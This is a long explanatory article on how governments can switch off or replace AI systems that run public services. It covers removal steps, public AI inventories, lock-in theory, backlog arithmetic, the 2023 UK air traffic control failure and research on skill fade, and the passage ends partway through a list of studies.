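# Switching off or replacing AI that runs government services

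## What it means to remove AI from a government service

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, read medical scans, pick tax returns for audit and search intelligence reports. AI here means software that has learned from data how to classify, predict or produce text, along with the data platforms that agencies build around it. Removing AI from a service means taking that software out while the public still needs the service. A government may want to do this because the system makes mistakes, the supplier raises its price or goes bankrupt, a court objects, or a new minister disagrees with the policy. Recently, the Pentagon began removing Claude, Anthropic's language model, while the UK government chose to keep the American company Palantir's data platform in the National Health Service until 2029.

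Much of the best evidence on removal concerns ordinary government IT, or older software in which a programmer wrote every rule. Some of it also applies to AI. Staff who stop doing a task lose practice whatever kind of machine does it, and a bad contract is just as binding. An important difference is that an office can in principle read a fixed set of rules and apply them by hand, but a model that learned from data has no such list.

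### The ladder of removal

The word "removal" covers actions of very different size. Take an invented office that pays housing benefit and receives 1,000 applications a week. An AI system reads the documents, works out what each household should get, and selects some claims for a fraud check. The steps open to the office run roughly from the smallest intervention to the largest:

1. Overriding one decision. The system refuses a claim because it has read a one-off redundancy payment as a monthly wage. A caseworker spots the error, sets the refusal aside and pays the claim, and the system carries on with the next application.
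2. Suspending the system. After a software update the same mistake turns up in dozens of files, so the manager switches the system off until the supplier mends it. Staff deal with the urgent cases and the rest wait.
3. Returning the work to staff. The supplier cannot mend the fault, and the office decides that caseworkers will assess every application themselves from now on.
4. Replacing the supplier or model. The office moves the assessments to another company's system, or keeps the software and changes the language model inside it. Claimants may notice nothing, and the office still depends on AI.
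5. Ending the function. The office gives up selecting claims for fraud checks, and neither a person nor a machine does it any more.

An override affects a single output, while a switch-off stops the whole system, temporarily or permanently. The service then depends on its fallback, which is how the office delivers the service while the system is off, whether through staff, simpler software or another AI system. Later steps are not always harder than earlier ones. Ending the fraud check might take one memo, while returning a thousand assessments a week to staff might take a year of hiring. Success at one step is also weak evidence that the next will work. If a caseworker corrects ten files a week, that shows overrides work, but not whether her office could do the other 990 without the system.

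### Legal power and practical ability

A government has the legal power to stop an AI system when a contract, a statute or a minister's authority allows someone to order it off. It has the practical ability to stop the system when the service can continue afterwards. Officials often have the legal power but not the practical ability, and sometimes they do not use the power even when a rule requires it.

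The White House budget office required U.S. agencies to make certain "high-impact" AI uses meet minimum risk practices by April 2026 or stop using them, according to the trade news site FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The Justice Department missed the deadline (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). In January the department had disclosed that the FBI was operating nine high-impact uses, and the bureau had completed the risk requirements for none of them.

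In practice, removing AI from a government service depends largely on staffing. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cutbacks. Rojas wanted AI agents to work with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring instead. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping people in the loop. If Rojas is right that his department has too few staff to review the AI's work, it also has too few to take that work over.

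In October 2026 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, credited call routing and voice recognition with handling 40 percent of calls to its national number, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The agency did not describe this telephone system as AI. If its commissioner ordered the system switched off, staff who now take 60 calls in every 100 would have to take all 100, an increase of about two-thirds. Their workload would probably grow by less than that, since the system likely handles the simpler calls.

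If the Social Security Administration removed AI from its phone lines, its staff would have to answer those calls. The agency cut 7,000 jobs in 2025 and moved more than 2,000 employees to the phones from claims processing and field offices (Federal News Network, *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, 2026). By the end of September 2026 it had 48,530 permanent staff, about 2,300 fewer than a year before, according to the inspector general's annual review (Foster, *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, 2026). Anyone added to the phones would therefore have to come from other work. The same would be true when replacing any AI system that handles a large share of cases.

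### Time, cost and lost service

Removability is how quickly a government can in practice take an AI system out of a function, at what cost, and with how much lost service. The time runs from the decision to remove the system until the function works without it. The cost includes hiring, retraining, a new contract and any period when the office pays for two ways of doing the same job. Lost service means the claims that go unpaid, arrive late or come out wrong in the meantime.

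The time a removal takes, the money it costs and the service lost trade off against each other. If the housing-benefit manager switches the system off on Monday, the removal takes a day and costs almost nothing at first. But suppose the remaining caseworkers can assess 300 applications a week to an acceptable standard, which is the office's fallback capacity. If 1,000 applications arrive each week, the queue grows by 700 every week. The manager could instead spend six months recruiting before the switch-off and lose very little service, but would pay for both the staff and the system during that time. A supplier's assurance that a customer can turn the product off in an hour therefore covers only the time. It also leaves out which step of the ladder the customer has in mind and what the fallback is.

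### Where governments used AI in 2026

The most detailed public count comes from the United States, where the law requires agencies to publish inventories. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) counts more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies for 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 figure. Not all of the growth is new use. FedScoop found that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting. The count also leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, a large gap when judging which uses of AI a state cannot do without.

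Where agencies gave the stage of a project, nearly 60 percent of uses were pilots or had not reached deployment, and most of those could presumably stop with little harm to the public. The rest are harder to judge because of how the government defines its terms. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a use as operational if an agency actively authorises it or actively uses it, so a chatbot that few employees open can be in the same category as a system that handles thousands of cases. "Retired" also includes projects that stopped during development. Agencies marked roughly 9 percent of the 2025 entries, more than 300 uses, as retired. This shows that they do drop AI projects, but it is weak evidence that they can withdraw a system on which a service relies.

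It can be hard to separate tools that advise from systems that decide. The current US test for high-impact AI is whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies classed 445 uses, about 12 percent, as high-impact. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 that agencies had stopped classing as risky, including tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all.

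Knowing how much authority an AI system has is not enough to tell how hard it would be to remove. A triage tool only advises, but if it decides the order in which agents read incoming threats, and there are too many to read unsorted, the office may be unable to work without it. An automatic system that settles forty small refunds a week has full authority, yet one clerk could easily replace it. Dependence on the State Department's chatbot, StateChat, is light. An official there estimated that it saves people about two hours a week, which is roughly what they would lose if it were removed.

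Other countries publish less. The UK register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Departments had published 125 records when the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page appeared. The number of contracts is much larger. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, cites over 1,500 across the UK public sector, worth a reported £3.35 billion. The two counts measure different things, because a record describes a tool and many contracts never produce a tool within the register's scope. Canada opened its first federal register in November 2025 with more than 400 entries, including early research projects, according to CKPG Today's *Ottawa launches public registry listing more than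 400 federal AI projects* (2025).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports in *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* that 58 percent of nearly 1,500 recorded public-sector uses of AI in the European Union were still in planning, pilot or development in 2024 data. It cautions that older and narrower uses may have become so commonplace that officials no longer report them. If so, the records are least complete for the systems that have had the longest time to become indispensable.

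In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI means systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. It plans to introduce the systems in phases and continuously assess their performance, but the announcement contains nothing about how a ministry would go back to working without them.

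The details of the UAE's plan have since changed. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. In September it unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor, 32 assistants that analyse policies and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The strategy that ministers approved on 25 November describes models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). "Supported by" is looser than "autonomous". Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, said in Computer Weekly's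 *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target was achievable if it counted AI-assisted services, but that trust, governance and accountability were holding back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The difference matters because a ministry that uses AI as an assistant keeps officials who know the work, but may lose them if agents complete it instead.

### Why dependence deepens with use

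The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other arrangements have developed around it and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised preferring technologies and arrangements in which mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to correct.

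By that account, the many government pilots are at the stage when removing AI costs little. But they have produced little of the knowledge they should. When the OECD tried to follow up earlier projects, it found few updated reports on how the pilots had turned out.

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how a lead can become permanent in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). In a simplified version of his model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between products A and B. Half of them prefer A by an amount d, and half prefer B by the same amount. Each earlier buyer adds r to a product's value, because wider use brings improvements and more people who know how to work it. A customer who prefers A will still buy B once

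n_B − n_A > d/r,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers. If d is 10 and r is 1, a lead of eleven is enough. From then on everybody buys B, whatever their taste, and the lead can only grow. Arthur showed that with random arrivals one product or the other eventually crosses the line, and that the winner need not be the better one. This is path dependence: early and partly accidental steps narrow the later choices.

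The UAE's new shared platform, FedAI, lets federal bodies share AI solutions and lower their development costs, so each ministry that joins makes joining cheaper for the next. Seventeen companies had signed up as partners by 27 November (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). A common platform may well be hard for ministries to leave, even if it makes it easier to swap one company's model for another's.

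The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000) that governments are more prone than markets to getting locked into earlier choices. A ministry that chooses badly does not lose its customers to a rival. Results are hard to measure, and politicians work to short horizons, so a minister who pays to abandon a system today may leave the benefit to a successor. Legislators also deliberately make some rules hard to change, which adds to the inertia.

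Oliver Williamson observed in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that a contract may begin with many bidders and end with two parties who cannot easily replace each other, because both have made investments worth little outside the relationship. A housing-benefit office, for example, has trained its caseworkers on one supplier's screens and linked its payment system to that supplier's software, while the supplier has learned the office's rules. The more of that investment a switch would destroy, the more each side can press the other on price and terms. Lock-in occurs when a customer would prefer another supplier but stays because leaving would cost too much.

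Brookings found contractors involved in 72 percent of the deployed AI uses for which US agencies gave the information, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. The OECD describes a vicious circle in which an administration without in-house skills buys them from outside, then lacks the knowledge to judge what it is buying or whom to recruit. Design can limit some of this dependence. The FBI's chief AI officer said the bureau builds its uses so that it can "plug and play" different models. This makes it easier to replace a model, but does not by itself help return the work to staff.

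### The case against paying for removability

All infrastructure creates dependence, and people mostly accept it. For example, no tax authority keeps the ability to return to paper ledgers, and nobody faults them for that. Fallback capacity costs money every year, whether or not it is used. An agency that pays two hundred caseworkers to stand ready for a shutdown that never comes could have used that money to pay claims faster. Where the automated service is quicker and more accurate than the one it replaced, going back would also do harm.

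The Social Security Administration could support this argument with figures. It reported that the average telephone wait fell from 28 minutes to 5.6 minutes in the two years to fiscal 2026, and that initial disability claims took 40 days less to process. The inspector general's review weakens the telephone figure somewhat, since the average leaves out callers who gave up and counts those who accept a callback as not waiting on hold. The commissioner responds that the whole industry measures waits this way. Even so, critics who want the old arrangement back have to explain why claimants would be better off.

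Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress compared AI to a utility rather than a capital investment, according to Will. She was concerned with flexibility, because tools had improved so much within a year, but the comparison is also useful here. A hospital could not do without electricity permanently, but it keeps a generator for outages and can usually buy power from another supplier. In the terms of the ladder, it has prepared for suspension and replacement, but not for a permanent return to working without electricity. A benefits agency might reasonably do the same for an AI system that works well, and spend nothing on the capacity to assess every claim by hand indefinitely.

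A court ruling, a supplier's bankruptcy or a security flaw can end a government's use of an AI system on a date the government did not choose, and benefit payments would still be due that week. Good performance is therefore a weaker reason to accept dependence on the system than it would be if only the government could end its use.

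## Estimating what happens if the system stops

An agency that might lose its AI system at short notice can estimate in advance how the loss would affect its service. Staff list everything that depends on the system. Managers decide how long the public could tolerate a stoppage, measure how many cases the office could handle without the AI, and compare the figures. The list is much harder to get right than the arithmetic, which takes a few minutes.

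A hypothetical benefits agency receives 20,000 claims a week. An AI system decides 16,000 of them, mostly the simpler ones. The agency's 400 caseworkers decide the other 4,000, or ten each.

### Listing what depends on the system

The list includes whatever the AI needs to run. The agency probably rents its model from a company that can withdraw it or swap it for a newer version. The system also depends on prompts, which are written instructions on how to treat a claim, and on workflow software that passes a claim from one step to the next. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so they need their own entry. The system also needs data feeds, such as wage records from the tax authority; contractors who maintain the connections; and the few employees who know the reasons for particular settings.

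The rest of the list is everything that depends on the AI's output. The payment system may collect its decisions every night. The fraud team may sort its work by the score the AI gives each claim, and local councils may use the award to decide which children get free school meals. The people running these services can do their jobs without knowing that an AI is involved, so the services are easy to leave off the list.

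The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. One tool was first used to select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to choose returns for ordinary audits. GAO found that all three uses shared a single entry in the inventory of AI uses, so anyone who relied on that entry and switched the tool off for one unit might have stopped work in the others. Several more AI uses ran on one data platform, whose licence contract the IRS was renewing only six months at a time. If a renewal fell through, they could all stop together.

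The fallback belongs on the list too, because a fault that stops the main system can also stop a fallback that depends on the same model, data or contractor.

### Setting the tolerable outage

The tolerable outage is the longest a service can be down or degraded before the harm becomes unacceptable. It depends on how waiting affects people, so engineers cannot work it out from the software. The benefits agency would have to ask when a typical claimant runs out of savings, misses the rent and faces eviction. It might conclude that nobody should wait more than four extra weeks.

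One limit will not suit every case. A claimant with no other income may be in trouble within days, while someone reporting a change of address can wait for months. Timing matters too, since an outage does less damage in a quiet month than just after a factory closes. Rules that regulators made in 2021 already require British banks to do something similar, by setting the maximum disruption they could tolerate in each important service and showing that they can stay within it.

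### Measuring fallback capacity

Multiplying the number of staff by their usual output often gives a poor first estimate of fallback capacity. Some staff may never have learned the task, or may have lost practice since the AI took it over. Others may have duties they cannot drop. Staff also need screens that let them enter a decision by hand, and they make more mistakes when rushed. A better method is to give a small team a representative batch of claims, turn the AI off for that batch, and count how many correct decisions the team makes in a week.

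The invented agency assumes that each caseworker can decide ten claims a week, because that is their current rate. But caseworkers now get the difficult claims, so they might decide the claims the AI now handles faster.

### Calculating the backlog

Let L be the number of claims that arrive each week and M the fallback capacity. If the AI is off for t weeks, then

backlog = (L − M) × t.

Once the system returns, the office can handle C claims a week. New claims keep arriving, so only the difference between C and L goes towards the backlog:

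weeks to clear = backlog / (C − L).

In the example, L is 20,000 and M is 4,000, so the queue grows by 16,000 claims a week. After eight weeks it holds 128,000. If the restored system and the caseworkers can together handle 22,000 claims a week, they can process 2,000 old claims a week on top of the new ones, and the backlog takes another 64 weeks to clear. An eight-week stop therefore disrupts the service for 72 weeks. To keep up by hand, the agency would need 2,000 caseworkers, five times as many as it has.

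Some of the assumptions matter more than others:

| Change to the example | Backlog at the end of the stop | Weeks to clear |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 128,000 | 64 |
| The stop lasts 4 weeks | 64,000 | 32 |
| 800 caseworkers during the stop | 96,000 | 48 |
| Restored capacity of 21,000 a week | 128,000 | 128 |
| Restored capacity of 24,000 a week | 128,000 | 32 |

Doubling the workforce cuts the backlog by only a quarter. Restoring capacity to 24,000 instead of 22,000 halves the recovery time. An agency with only enough computing power and staff for normal demand will therefore recover very slowly.

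To compare the result with the tolerable outage, the agency needs to know how long individual people wait. Suppose it takes claims in order of arrival. By the end of the eight weeks its caseworkers have decided 32,000 claims, which is everything that arrived in the first 1.6 weeks. The last of those claimants has waited from week 1.6 to week 8, or 6.4 weeks. Those who applied later wait slightly less, because the restored system reaches them sooner. In general,

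longest wait = t × (1 − M/L).

When M is a fifth of L, the longest wait is 80 percent of the length of the stop, so a four-week limit allows a five-week stop. If the agency thinks it could repair or replace the system within five weeks, it can manage with its current staff. If a replacement would take six months, the agency would need a fallback capacity of about 16,900 claims a week to stay within the limit, which would take nearly 1,700 caseworkers.

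Triage, or sorting claims by urgency, changes who waits. Suppose 3,000 of the weekly claims come from people with no other income. The caseworkers can decide all of these first and still have time for 1,000 others. The backlog is the same size, but everyone has some other income when they join it. The sorting takes time, though, particularly if the AI used to do it. At three minutes a claim, 20,000 claims need 1,000 hours a week, or about 29 full-time staff. Those staff would otherwise have decided 290 claims a week, so the backlog after eight weeks rises to about 130,000.

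Alternatively, the office could concentrate on the simple claims. If a caseworker can decide 20 of those a week, 400 caseworkers can decide 8,000, and the backlog after eight weeks would be smaller, at 96,000. Keeping up with all new claims would then take 1,200 caseworkers instead of 2,000. But the backlog would include 32,000 difficult claims that nobody had started. When the AI returned, it would take over the simple claims again, but the 4,000 new difficult claims arriving each week would take up all the caseworkers' time. Without overtime or new staff, they would never clear the old difficult claims. The formula for clearing time is only right if the spare capacity can work on the claims that are waiting.

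### A measured failure: UK air traffic control in August 2023

The failure of a flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 shows how far such an estimate can be trusted. The air traffic control company NATS ran the system, which used fixed rules, not AI, to convert flight plans into a form that UK controllers' equipment could read. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel the regulator appointed, gives the rates for automatic and manual processing of the plans.

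At 08:32 the system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software mistook one for the other and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, but it ran the same software and shut down too when it received the same plan. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

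The automatic system typically processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. Staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. NATS had seven terminals for manual entry at its Swanwick centre, because staff normally only corrected the few plans that the software rejected. Its Prestwick centre had more terminals, but the staff there had not learned to enter full plans, so counting terminals would have overstated the fallback capacity. According to NATS, the work was mostly manual in the late 1990s, and much of it became automatic in 2004.

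Controllers' equipment held four hours of flight data, so flights could continue at first. But that data went out of date as aircraft changed speed or route, and staff could not keep up. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after it had stopped, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

With an inflow of 800 plans an hour and a fallback capacity of 60, the formula gives a backlog of about 4,400 plans. The actual queue never grew that large, and far fewer flights were cancelled. NATS (2023) reported more than 1,500 cancellations that day and delays to about 575 of the 5,500 flights that operated. The European agency Eurocontrol counted over 2,000 cancellations, according to a parliamentary question on Parallel Parliament.

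There are several reasons for the gap. The stored data covered most flights for the first few hours. One flight can probably generate several plan messages, since airlines revise their plans. The restrictions also reduced the inflow, because a cancelled flight does not need its plan entered. The formula should suit a benefits agency better, because an agency cannot cancel claimants as airlines cancel flights, but it would still have to allow for a rise in demand. Airlines tend to change more flight plans during disruption, according to the Civil Aviation Authority, and benefit claimants who hear nothing are likely to call or apply again.

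The method works much better for the recovery. A six-hour fault affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and some did not get home until the following weekend. It was a busy bank holiday and other flights filled up within hours, so airlines had very little spare capacity for the people already waiting.

NATS told the panel that its staff could work by hand for about two hours before it had to restrict flights, however much data it stored. Two hours was in effect the longest outage it could tolerate while running a full service, and the repair took three times as long. The engineer qualified to restart the system fully was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

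More staff could have raised the fallback capacity. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra people, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, to reach 80 percent of the automatic rate. This would cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS expected the extra manual entry to cause an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that the expansion was not justified, but asked NATS to look at cheaper options. The panel put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would have to prevent a failure of this size every seven to nine years to pay for themselves.

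The comparison between the two processing rates and the problem with the backup apply equally to AI. But AI is harder to plan for, because a model that learned from data can keep running while its answers get worse, whereas the flight-planning software stopped and set off an alarm. The agency may not know when the decline began or how many past decisions it has to check.

### Why the list comes out incomplete

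NATS's investigators wrote that frequent changes to its systems made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of them. They classed this as a minor finding, but the panel reclassified it as major. By July 2024, NATS had discovered that the 2018 version of its software contained a check that would have sent the Los Angeles plan to a person and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not have noticed its removal. AI suppliers often update their models, and a customer could lose a useful behaviour in the same way.

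Old systems are a wider problem because new AI tools often take their data from them. A 2025 government review classed 28 percent of UK public sector systems as legacy IT, meaning outdated technology, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. The science and technology department suspended its reporting scheme for these systems in 2025 because of the burden on other departments, according to another answer on the site. In May 2026 the department's top official told MPs that it could not produce a prioritised list of legacy systems across government. Its 2024 data left out the NHS, the police and local councils, and nobody had updated it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The official added that scores for how outdated a system was did not reliably show where staff used manual workarounds. An agency needs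 to know about those workarounds to estimate what it could fall back on.

Auditors keep finding gaps in government AI inventories, which ought to be a good starting point for the list. At the IRS, GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, about half of the inventory. Nearly 10 percent of entries did not give the status of the AI use, such as whether it was active or paused, or its stage of development. At least 10 percent left out a business unit that was involved. The team that ran the inventory had lost over three-quarters of its staff, and in 2025 it suspended quality reviews and accepted partial entries. The team preferred an incomplete record to none, which is reasonable for a register but gives little help to someone planning for a shutdown.

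Other agencies had less information to start from. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the US Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one, and its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses. A minister told the UK Parliament in February 2026 that the country has no single compulsory system for counting every AI tool that departments operate, according to Parallel Parliament. Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI since February 2025. Many of those statements are hard to find or say little of substance, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

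These registers mainly inform the public and overseers, so an agency may still have better internal records when its entry has little detail. At the IRS, however, the auditors examined the internal inventory and found some of the gaps there.

AI inside contractors' products is the hardest kind to list. The IRS pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials told GAO they had not known the company was using AI. The agency's criminal investigators also had several AI tools from contractors that were missing from the inventory. About 80 percent of the IRS's listed AI uses involved contractors to some degree, but as of May 2025 its purchasing office had not tried to check existing contracts for AI, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. Searching for the term "AI" would miss some cases, because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants and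 let the supplier choose the technology.

Agencies sometimes receive AI they didn't ask for. In a separate review of AI purchasing, GAO reported that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, acquired software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot as an extra. An agency in this position may have no contract terms covering the AI, and so no agreed right to learn when the model changes. The Pentagon had a similar problem when some of its contractors could not certify that they had removed Claude.

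Some governments are trying to fill the gaps. The White House budget office now directs US agencies to require vendors to disclose their use of AI where appropriate, which should help more with new contracts than old ones. Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing* reports that Britain's Government Digital Service plans to set stricter standards for recording digital assets and to start mapping government supply chains towards the end of 2026.

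An agency can also find missing entries by experiment. The air traffic panel recommended that airlines, airports and NATS regularly rehearse major outages together. The benefits agency could run a small rehearsal by announcing a planned stop and switching its AI off for one quiet morning. If the fraud team had no cases to work on, or a council rang to ask where its award data was, the agency could add that dependency to its list.

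## Whether staff can take the work back

The invented benefits agency's fallback capacity of 4,000 claims a week depends on its 400 caseworkers knowing how to decide the claims the AI now handles and being in practice. The longer the AI runs, the less safe it is to assume this.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the people who watch over automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can, she observed, and leave the operator to check that the machine works and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, but the operator no longer gets the practice needed to maintain it. A once-experienced operator may be a beginner again by the time the machine breaks down, which is when the work is hardest.

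Bainbridge doubted that monitoring an automated system could replace running it by hand. Even a motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants made operators log the readings to hold their attention, but people can copy figures without taking them in. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned the job by doing it manually, and that their successors would lack those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because staff so rarely have to step in.

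A caseworker has some advantages over a plant operator, such as having days to decide and being able to look up a rule. But like plant operators, caseworkers recall what they use often, and they understand a procedure properly only after applying it and seeing the result.

### Five ways to lose fallback capacity

An agency can lose its fallback capacity in several ways, and more than one can happen at once:

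- Managers cut posts. The agency is already 1,600 caseworkers short of a full manual service, however good its 400 are.
- Skills fade. Skill fade is the loss of a person's ability to do a task that a machine now does for them.
- Unwritten knowledge leaves when people retire. An old hand may know that one large employer's payslips always leave out overtime, or whom to ring at the tax authority when a wage record looks wrong.
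- New staff never learn the task. Someone who joined after the AI arrived has nothing to forget.
- The volume grows. If claims rise by 5 percent a year, the agency will receive about 32,600 a week after ten years and need 3,260 caseworkers to decide them by hand.

Recruitment can make up for cut posts, but recruits need somebody to teach them. Practice keeps skills fresh but doesn't make up for having too few staff. Managers can cut posts within a year, while turnover removes experienced staff more slowly. If a tenth of the caseworkers leave each year and their replacements only check the AI's work, after ten years about a third of the staff will have decided a claim without the AI's help.

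### Doctors and pilots without their machines

The best-known measurement of skill fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced it. They counted only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports these figures from the original paper. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

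Critics have offered other explanations for the fall in detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. If 648 of the later examinations were done without AI, the other 734 presumably used it. Doctors may have kept the AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among the rest.

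*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill in a preplanned Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent with the AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with the AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, after adjusting for differences between patients.

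The Norwegian trial does not quite rule out skill fade. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a slight rise. The AI had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and many of the extra growths the software found in an earlier randomised trial were that small.

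The Polish result still gives a sense of scale. If caseworkers lost a fifth of their correct decisions, as the doctors lost about a fifth of their detections, the agency's fallback capacity would drop from 4,000 claims a week to about 3,200. That loss of 800 is small beside the 16,000 claims for which the agency has no caseworkers. But there is no strong reason to expect caseworkers to lose the same fraction. Spotting a shape in a moving picture and applying benefit rules to a file are different skills, and neither group of researchers tested doctors after many years with AI.

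Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others when a job is automated. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. Even pilots who seldom practised still read the instruments and handled the controls reasonably well. They did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error, and seven were at least two nautical miles out at the point where a pilot has to give up a landing. When the researchers secretly gave the altimeter a fault, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 strayed from their assigned height. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study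 cannot show how much skill they had lost.

Manual flying skills fade too, according to *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. If the same is true of office work, how recently a caseworker has decided claims by hand would predict her skill better than her years of service.

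Casework is more like navigating an aircraft than steering it. A caseworker has to remember a procedure, keep track of which steps are complete and notice when two records disagree. Pilots did badly at these things, although unlike caseworkers they could not stop to consult a manual. The benefits agency's caseworkers still decide the difficult claims, which should keep their judgement in practice. They are more likely to lose speed on ordinary claims, where most of the backlog would be.

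### Learning a task with AI at hand

Most recent experiments with AI assistants study a different loss, in which people never learn the task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 71 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for those who had never had it. An earlier version of the experiment found a much wider gap, 57 percent against 74, but its rules for excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the difference.

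How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. Both kinds of user had scored about the same on a test beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect their motivation.

That experiment took about fifteen minutes and the participants had no stake in the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several longer or more realistic tests:

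- Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn a new programming library, some of them with AI. The AI group scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and had not finished significantly faster.
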